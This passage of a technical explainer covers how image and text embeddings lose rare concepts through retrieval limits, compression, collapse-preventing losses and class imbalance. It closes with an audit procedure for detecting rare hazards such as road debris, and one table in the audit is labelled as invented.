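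The six possible answers were equally common in this experiment, so size and clutter caused the failure, not rarity. The same problem would arise with a mattress far down a busy road. The gap was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on paired color questions was about 4% with whole-image vectors, 17% with a readout guided by the question, and 33% with a readout given the object's location.

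### What one vector per item can retrieve

Moderators sometimes need to search a stored collection for everything that fits a new description. A search system embeds the description as a query and returns the *k* items with the highest similarity. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that an embedding with too few dimensions cannot return every possible combination of items. If each set of *k* items out of *n* must be retrievable, with scores at least 2γ above those of all other items, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

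*d* ≥ log (*n* choose *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof treats each query as a point on a sphere. Queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so only a limited number fit on the sphere. For a million items and γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, and returning every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296.

The theorem concerns every conceivable combination, but a filter for a fixed list of harms needs much less. A filter with twenty categories, for example, needs only twenty scores. The theorem also doesn't depend on frequency, so the limit applies equally to common and rare items.

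Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that the limit is also fairly mild. The number of dimensions needed for the largest possible margin grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*). For pairs of items (*k* = 2), increasing the collection from a million items to a billion multiplies that number by only about 1.5. A constructed task in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) is much harder for single vectors, because the dimension they need grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

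Real models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and queries such as "who likes apples?", each answered by two documents. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the answers among their top 100 results. In a version with 46 documents, 12 dimensions are enough in principle, but models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents as text, answered every query correctly.

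Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute poor retrieval to how models embed queries. For 20 search datasets, they froze the document embeddings and used the known answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. These vectors found at least 95% of the answers on nearly all datasets. Queries embedded by models rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. On one group of datasets, fine-tuning a large model raised recall on the training questions to 98.2%, but recall on new questions was 24.5%.

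This resembles the similarity threshold above, where a good comparison vector existed but a written description did not produce it. The 95% figure overstates how much the embeddings contain. When a question has one correct document and all embeddings have the same length, using that document's own embedding as the query always ranks it first, even if the encoder assigned the embedding at random. The calculation therefore shows only that the documents are distinguishable, not that their relevant meaning survived.

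### Compressing stored embeddings

Storing billions of embeddings is expensive, so operators often compress them. They may keep only the top principal components, truncate each vector to its first coordinates, or store each number with fewer bits (quantization). Compression can remove a concept that training encoded only weakly.

Keeping the top 100 components in the 512-number example preserves 99.96% of the variance but removes the threat direction. Threats are too rare to affect which components are kept. At one in 100,000 posts, they add 2.5% to the variance along their direction, but in a sample of 100,000 posts, chance can make the estimated variances of the faint directions differ from the true value by up to about 13%.

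The table shows how far the best linear readout could still separate threats from ordinary posts after compression, assuming the strong and faint directions have no special alignment with the coordinates. The quantized versions use evenly spaced levels covering four standard deviations on either side of the average, except the one-bit version, which keeps only the sign.

| Stored version | Separation in standard deviations |
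|---|---|
| All 512 numbers, full precision | 50 |
| All 512 numbers, 8 bits each | 46 |
| All 512 numbers, 4 bits each | 8 |
| All 512 numbers, 1 bit each | 1.5 |
| Top 128 principal components | 13 |
| First 128 coordinates | 13 |
| First 64 coordinates | 0.7 |
| Top 100 principal components | 0 |

Mild compression is nearly harmless here, but the signal disappears quickly once the embedding has fewer numbers left than it had strong directions. One-bit storage does similar damage even though it keeps every coordinate, because its rounding errors are much larger than the variation along the faint directions.

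Principal components can also serve some groups of people worse than others. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) shows that the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original data and the compressed version, can be larger for one group than for another of the same size. As *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) recounts, the experiments compared people with lower and higher levels of education. The 2018 paper therefore measures each group's loss against the best compression for that group alone:

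loss = ‖*Y* − *Z*‖² − ‖*Y* − *Ŷ*‖²

*Y* is the group's data, *Z* is the shared compressed version and *Ŷ* is the best version for this group with the same number of dimensions. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) also notes that ordinary principal components can leave some groups with substantial excess loss.

The groups in the 2018 comparison were similar in size, so a group can be treated unequally without being rare. Reconstruction error, even when measured separately for each group, would barely increase if a faint concept were lost. In the 512-number example, dropping the 412 faint directions removes only 0.3% of the squared length of a post containing a threat, but it removes everything that identified the threat.

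### Averages after compression

Studies of text embeddings often report that compression lowers performance only slightly. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) combined dimension reduction with quantization for five models. With at most 0.01% of the original storage, about 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its search score. With 1% of the storage, it kept 96.0% of its search score.

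Eleven bits can distinguish only 2,048 kinds of text, so a vector compressed to that size cannot hold many independent details. Eleven bits were enough for the classification tasks because those tasks required broad distinctions, such as whether a review is positive, and because the researchers fitted the principal components separately for each dataset. A company that compresses one archive for many later uses does not have that advantage.

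One of the five classification datasets contains toxic comments, but the main results give only the average across all five. When Kisako and colleagues compressed another model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to about 0.1% of its size, the average score fell from 89.51 to 88.62. The drop could reflect a loss of about 0.9 points on every dataset or about 4.5 points on toxic comments alone. Even a separate score for toxic comments would combine common insults with much rarer threats.

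Losses also vary with the model and task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* reports that truncating E5-large to 128 dimensions lowered its classification score by about 13 points. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five models kept 94% to 98% of their patent search performance at 512 dimensions, but 62.5% to 80.4% at 64.

Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors remained after compression to the top principal components. When they reduced one sentence encoder's embeddings from 384 dimensions to 64, sentences kept 50.6% of their neighbors on average. In older word embeddings, the share varied widely from word to word. Items with less of their squared length in the retained directions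 tended to lose more neighbors, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency.

Averages can therefore hide large losses on particular items, but rare categories don't necessarily suffer most. In the same study, a measure of crowding around each query predicted search losses in a collection of scientific claims but not in a collection of medical documents. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) offers a counterexample. Encoders trained so that their shortened embeddings work well were up to 2% more accurate on new, rare classes than encoders trained the ordinary way.

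### Tracing a miss to its cause

Loganathan and colleagues come closest to linking errors to discarded directions, but they studied neighbors and search results, not filters for harmful content. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) similarly finds that search models have blind spots for particular people and things, and that simple probes can predict them. Markov and colleagues and Hong and colleagues measured what their filters caught or excluded, but not which embedding directions were responsible, so their results cannot show that collapse caused a filter to miss anything.

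To establish that, a researcher would have to collect the harmful items a filter missed and fit a probe for that kind of harm on the same embeddings. If the probe found the missed items along a low-variance direction, and magnifying that direction made the filter catch them, then the filter missed them because the embeddings represented the concept too weakly. If the probe failed on the filter's embeddings but succeeded on the encoder's patch or token vectors, the information was lost when the encoder combined those vectors into a single embedding. To attribute the misses to collapse during training, the researcher would also have to compare the encoder with one that saw the same data but kept more directions in use.

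## Ways to keep rare concepts in the embedding

Engineers can change the training loss, the training data or the tool that reads the embedding. Each addresses a different way of losing a rare concept. Few published tests report recall on rare concepts separately.

### Losses that spread the variance

The most direct response to dimensional collapse is to penalize it during training. *VICReg* (2021) does this with the loss

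*L* = λ*s*(*Z*, *Z*′) + μ[*v*(*Z*) + *v*(*Z*′)] + ν[*c*(*Z*) + *c*(*Z*′)]

*v*(*Z*) = (1/*d*) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(*z*ⱼ) + 0.0001))

*c*(*Z*) = (1/*d*) Σ_{i≠j} *C*ᵢⱼ²

*Z* and *Z*′ contain the *d*-number outputs for the two altered copies of every image in a batch, and *C* is the covariance matrix of one set of outputs. The term *s* is the average squared difference between the two copies' outputs, *v* penalizes any coordinate with a standard deviation below 1, and *c* penalizes coordinates that vary together.

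Barlow Twins has a similar aim. Its loss is

*L* = Σᵢ (1 − *R*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} *R*ᵢⱼ²

where *R*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, across the batch, between coordinate *i* of one copy and coordinate *j* of the other. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains the main difference: Barlow Twins rewards agreement between the copies, while VICReg's variance term applies to each copy separately. Correlation also ignores scale, so in Barlow Twins a faint feature counts as much as a prominent one if both copies agree on it.

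Both losses depend on what is in the batch. If one image in 10,000 shows a mattress, about 90% of 1,024-image batches contain no mattresses. In those batches, a coordinate that responds only to mattresses is constant and incurs almost the full penalty. Training can lower the penalty by making the coordinate vary with something common, such as the brightness of the sky. That raises the rank of the embeddings without adding information about mattresses.

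The same penalties can preserve details that class labels leave out. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues, 2023) added the variance and covariance terms to ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, at several layers. Linear probes on a ResNet-50 improved from 54.8% to 70.5% on aircraft types and from 42.8% to 45.3% on iNaturalist, whose classes vary widely in size. The method also beat a network trained without the penalties on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. These are overall scores, so they don't show how much the rarest classes gained.

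### The isotropic Gaussian target

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in every direction. Part of the argument concerns linear readouts trained with a penalty λ on large weights. With *N* training images, the penalty shrinks the readout's weight along a direction of variance *v* to *Nv*/(*Nv* + λ) of its correct value.

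In the 512-number example, with 10,000 images and λ = 1, the readout keeps 99.99% of the correct weight along a strong direction but only half along a faint one. If the same total variance were spread evenly, the readout would keep 99.95% along every direction, which is an advantage for faint concepts. But the proof compares two embeddings that already contain the same features, so it doesn't show that the Gaussian target makes an encoder learn more features.

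The target also limits how far a rare concept can stand out. In a Gaussian, the highest 1 in 10,000 values average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean. If training reached the target exactly, the average mattress embedding could be no farther out than that, and there would be no gap between the mattresses and ordinary images. A readout could still find the mattresses, but a little noise would mix the two groups. In the 512-number example, the gap was 50 standard deviations.

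In practice, LeJEPA does not reach its target of isotropic embeddings. Its regularizer, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. Das and Chaudhari (*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, 2026) constructed batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each that varied in only 32 directions. They adjusted these batches to score well on SIGReg, and 90% of them passed as isotropic. More random directions did not help SIGReg detect the collapse, but larger batches did.

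They also found a conflict within the loss. When all copies of an image have embeddings of the same length, the term that pulls the copies together is proportional to the squared length times how much their directions differ. Training therefore shortens the embeddings of images whose copies differ in direction. A mattress that appears in only some crops of its image could cause such a difference. Das and Chaudhari's own regularizer allows uneven lengths, and it raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 78.92% to 81.00%. They argue that equal variance is best only for the worst possible task, and that natural tasks can benefit from unequal variance.

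Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, spread the variance by a different route. Their encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate, and training draws a random vector from that distribution. To the contrastive loss they add

(1/2*d*) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

They report less dimensional collapse than ordinary contrastive training, with accuracy at least as good. But the added term is smallest when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which would give all images the same distribution. The random noise also adds variance in every direction, so the sampled vectors can have a flatter spectrum even if the means have collapsed. Tools should therefore use the means, and engineers should measure the spectrum on the means too.

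### A test on naval mines

*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested SIGReg on detecting mines in sonar images. The researchers trained an encoder on unlabelled patches from 1,170 images of the seabed, which contained 437 mine-like objects. After further training with labels, the encoder found 90.9% of the mines, compared with 88.1% for DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder of about the same size trained on 1.7 billion images. The test set had only 86 patches, so if half of them showed mines, the difference is about one mine.

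On a harder task with three classes, SIGReg had an F1 of 0.820, SimCLR 0.801 and VICReg 0.800. The scores varied by 0.018 to 0.038 between runs, so the choice among these losses hardly mattered. Kwon and colleagues applied SIGReg to a projector output of only 16 numbers, so its score is further evidence that a good result on a hazard doesn't require a high-rank output. They also removed the color changes that suit ordinary photographs, and found that keeping the usual augmentations could substantially hurt performance.

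There were few mines in total, but they were not rare as a share of the data, since about a quarter of the images contained a labelled object. The results are therefore more relevant to small datasets than to concepts that make up a tiny share of the data, such as a mattress that appears in one image out of 10,000.

### The preference for clusters of equal size

Losses that spread variance can also work against rare concepts. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that a simplified VICReg becomes a form of K-means clustering when the term that matches copies has most of the weight. K-means divides data into groups to minimize the total squared distance between each point and its group's average. Splitting *N* images into two groups whose averages lie δ apart reduces this total by *Np*(1 − *p*)δ², where *p* is the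 share of images in one group. A split that isolates the mattresses therefore reduces the total only 1/2,500 as much as an equal split with the same gap.

Assran and colleagues tested the effect by changing the composition of batches while keeping every image equally likely overall. When batches of 1,024 ImageNet images came from two classes instead of 960, VICReg's accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points. SimCLR, with larger batches from eight classes, lost 11.2 points. A masked autoencoder, which has no term that spreads variance across the batch, lost 0.1 points. No class was rare in this experiment, so it shows that uneven batches can reduce accuracy but doesn't show that rare classes are lost. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders lost only about one point on an uneven version of ImageNet, but that test was far less extreme because random batches from the dataset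 still contain many classes.

In another experiment, Assran and colleagues placed a handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, with the most common digit in about 20% of images and the rarest in about 6%. They trained encoders with a method that assigns images to clusters and compares the cluster sizes with a chosen distribution. An image's nearest neighbors in the embedding space had different digits when the chosen sizes were equal, but the same digit when the sizes matched the digits' actual frequencies.

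A frequency ratio of about three to one was enough to make the encoder lose or weaken a feature that every image contained. The researchers describe the digit as discarded, but nearest neighbors can't show whether it was erased or only weakly encoded, which a probe for the digit could have settled.

Matching the cluster sizes to the data also helped on iNaturalist. Accuracy rose from 29.1% with equal sizes to 32.1% with the true class sizes, which engineers usually don't know, and to 30.1% with a generic uneven distribution. But the generic distribution lowered accuracy when the encoder was trained on ImageNet, where classes are about equally large. Its accuracy on iNaturalist fell from 41.9% with equal cluster sizes to 22.0% with uneven ones.

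Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that an embedding will keep rare concepts. *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2024) describes a method that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of codes, and proves that, at the optimum, every code receives an equal share of the data. With a million images and 1,000 codes, each code gets 1,000 images. If only 100 of the images show mattresses, a code that contains all of them must also contain 900 other images. With 10,000 codes, each code gets 100 images, so the mattresses could fill one exactly, but the equal-share rule doesn't favor that division over any other equal division.

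*JEPAMatch* (2026) replaces the single Gaussian with one for each class, because a single Gaussian conflicts with separate class clusters. It computes each class's center from the labelled and confidently classified images in the batch. Most batches would contain no such images for a class as rare as mattresses.

### When faint directions are mostly noise

Keeping every direction can also make a readout worse. In the fine-grained recognition study described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that bird, car and aircraft types overlapped along the coordinate with the least variance but separated much better along the one with the most. They concluded that low-variance coordinates mainly add noise. Training the encoder to ignore these coordinates, along with others that mattered little to the loss, raised accuracy on 200 kinds of bird from 63.98% to 66.17%. With a fifth of the labels, or about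 six images per species, accuracy rose from 42.63% to 49.69%.

The larger gain with fewer labels makes sense because a readout trained on few examples can easily mistake noise for a pattern. An engineer with ten mattress images would have the same problem. But each bird species made up about 0.5% of the training images, 50 times the share of mattresses. That frequency alone would tend to give substantial variance to a coordinate that separated several species. This method would suppress a coordinate that responded only to mattresses, because its variance would be as low as that of noise.

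### Copying and reweighting rare examples

If people have labelled the rare images, engineers can make them count for more in training. The simplest way is oversampling, which repeats each rare image several times. Fang and colleagues proved that, in their model of supervised training, repeating each image *w* times has the same effect as having *w* times as many images in the class.

We can use this to estimate how many copies a class needs. In the example from the section on supervised training, with a million images and both penalties set to 0.00001, a class needed more than *N*²λ_Wλ_H = 100 images to avoid merging or vanishing. Suppose the mattress class has 50.

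- With two copies of each image, the class counts as 100. But *N* grows to 1,000,050, which raises the threshold to 100.01, so the class is still just short.
- With three copies, the class counts as 150 and the threshold is 100.02, so the class is safely above it.

Hong and Ling suggest choosing the oversampling rate from the threshold in this way, because excessive copying wastes computation and can harm accuracy on new images. It can also push other rare classes below the threshold. With 2,000 copies of each mattress image, *N* rises to about 1.1 million and the threshold to 121, so a class of ladders with 110 images would now fall below it.

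Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare images without copying them. In the squared-error version of the model, a weight *w* lifts a class of *n* images above the threshold when *w*²*n* exceeds *N*²λ_Wλ_H. The 50 mattress images therefore need a weight of just over 1.41. Reweighting has a stronger effect than copying because the penalty on the embeddings still includes each image only once.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee good accuracy on rare classes. Fang and colleagues tried oversampling rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on FashionMNIST, with common classes 1,000 times as large as rare ones. With five common classes, the best rate raised VGG-11's accuracy on the rare classes from 20.30% to 57.22%. With seven, the best rate raised ResNet-18's accuracy only from 5.53% to 8.13%, which is still worse than guessing. The rate of 1,000, which makes all classes equally large, was never the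 best.

Copying images of a mattress adds no new views of it, so a network can memorize the few it has. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) notes that the embeddings of rare classes tend to vary more in validation images than in training images, and attributes this to overfitting. Fang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the whole classifier, so part of the improvement may come from its final stage rather than the embedding.

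Oversampling can help self-supervised training too, provided someone knows which images show the hazard. In the linear theory of Simon and colleagues, a mattress takes about 2,500 times as long to learn as an equally large feature present in half of all images. With 100 copies of each mattress image, the factor falls to about 26. If the common feature took one epoch to learn, the mattress would then take about 26 epochs, which fits within a 100-epoch training run.

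### Collecting more rare cases

New images provide the variety that copies lack, but finding them by random sampling takes a lot of work. If one image in 10,000 shows a mattress, collecting 1,000 mattress images means checking about 10 million. Markov and colleagues used active learning to select texts for content moderation, and hateful threats were about 22 times as common in the selected texts as in a random sample. If a similar search worked equally well for mattresses, only about 450,000 images would need checking.

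A search for more images of a rare hazard, such as a mattress on the road, should not rely only on the encoder being improved. If that encoder places mattresses among ordinary roads, it will be little help in finding them. The search could also use drivers' reports, sudden braking and text descriptions. In supervised training, the new images also need their own labels. If 1,000 mattress images are labelled "road", their embeddings could still collapse together with those of other road images.

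Synthetic images are another source. Kwon and colleagues added about 256,000 artificial sonar patches to their 153,000 real ones and reported consistent gains, even though the artificial patches were grayscale and the real ones were in color.

### Reading the embedding differently

Changing the readout usually takes less compute than retraining the encoder, and it is enough when the embedding still contains the concept. Whitening, for example, applies the rescaling behind the Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings, so any tool that takes them as input can use it. In the 512-number example, the squared distance between two ordinary images after whitening averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64, and the mattress adds 2,500 to it instead of 0.25.

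Whitening also makes a nearest-neighbor search worse at finding common objects, because 412 faint directions then supply 80% of the distance between ordinary images. Suppose a common object shifts the embedding by 5 along a strong direction. This adds 25 to the squared distance both before and after whitening, but that is 0.9 standard deviations before and only 0.4 after. Estimation errors add to the noise. If the covariance were estimated from only 1,000 images, the smallest estimated variance would be about a tenth of the true one, and whitening would give new images roughly ten times too much variance in that direction.

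Earlier layers may hold details that the final embedding has lost. Ray combines 512 numbers from the last block of a ResNet-18 with 128 from an earlier block, which responds more to texture. The complete detector had an average AUC of 94.83%, compared with 89.67% for a nearest-neighbor detector. But its training also included examples of unfamiliar images, so the whole gain cannot be credited to the earlier layer. For small objects, the best evidence is the SigLIP experiment of Michalkiewicz and colleagues, in which details could be read from patch vectors but not from a single whole-image vector.

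A second encoder, trained on broader data, can supply features that the main one never learned. Domain filtering uses a second encoder while the system runs, and Teacher-Guided Training uses one only during training. If two detectors each catch 80% of mattresses and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. The gain is smaller when their encoders were trained on similar images, because they will often miss the same things. False alarms also add up, so each detector needs a stricter threshold. Broader training data doesn't guarantee better results. The sonar encoder, which learned from far fewer images, matched DINOv3 on mines, and Balestriero and LeCun report that encoders trained directly on galaxy images beat both DINOv2 and DINOv3 on those images.

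For a hazard that engineers can name, the most direct readout is a probe trained on labelled examples. The number of examples in published tests varies enormously:

| Test | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Pathology probes on rare-cancer benchmarks | 5 or 10 |
| Bird species, Wang and colleagues | about 6, 15 or 30 per species |
| Sonar mines, Kwon and colleagues | 706 patches, mines and non-mines together |
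| Artificially rare CIFAR-10 classes, Liu and colleagues | 25,000 in total |

These studies do not establish a minimum number of examples. In the bird test, the improved encoder's accuracy rose from 49.69% with about six images per species to 60.84% with 15 and 66.17% with 30, so even 30 may not have been enough. A probe for a single hazard has an easier task than one that distinguishes 200 species, but it needs a much lower false-positive rate.

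### An audit for rare hazards

Engineers start an audit by listing hazards before they see any results. An entry like "object on the road" is too broad, because good results on tires could hide bad ones on mattresses. The list should have separate entries for different sizes, distances and lighting conditions where these could matter. The engineers should also leave a few hazards out of all training and tuning, since performance on these gives some indication of how the system handles hazards that nobody listed.

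They then choose a false-positive rate and set each tool's threshold using ordinary images. A car that processes ten images per second sees 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.01% means 3.6 false alarms an hour. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000 independent ordinary images with no false alarms. To be equally confident that recall exceeds 90%, they need 29 examples of the hazard with no misses. The examples should come from different drives, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

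At the same false-positive rate, the engineers compare the deployed tool with a probe on the embedding and, where possible, a probe on the patch vectors. They fit the probes on one set of images and measure recall on another. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Hazard | Deployed tool | Probe on embedding | Probe on patch vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | 22% | 94% | 95% |
| Ladder | 93% | 95% | 95% |
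| Distant tire | 10% | 14% | 81% |
| Fallen cyclist | 35% | 38% | 40% |

The embedding represents mattresses well enough, so the deployed tool needs to change. For distant tires, the information is in the patch vectors but is lost or hard to read after the encoder combines them. For fallen cyclists, every readout does badly, either because the encoder lacks the concept or because the probes had too few examples. Training the probes on more examples and trying a second encoder would help tell these explanations apart before anyone pays to retrain the encoder.

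The engineers should repeat the audit whenever they compress the embedding or fine-tune the encoder. In the 512-number example, keeping only the top 100 components would remove the mattress entirely. Fine-tuning can do damage even with relevant data. For example, further self-supervised training on sonar images lowered the performance of encoders pretrained on large image collections by 10 to 13 percentage points. After either change, the engineers should test the old probe with its old threshold, because the car would be running that probe, and then fit a new one. If only the old probe fails, the concept has moved within the embedding, and replacing the probe will restore detection.
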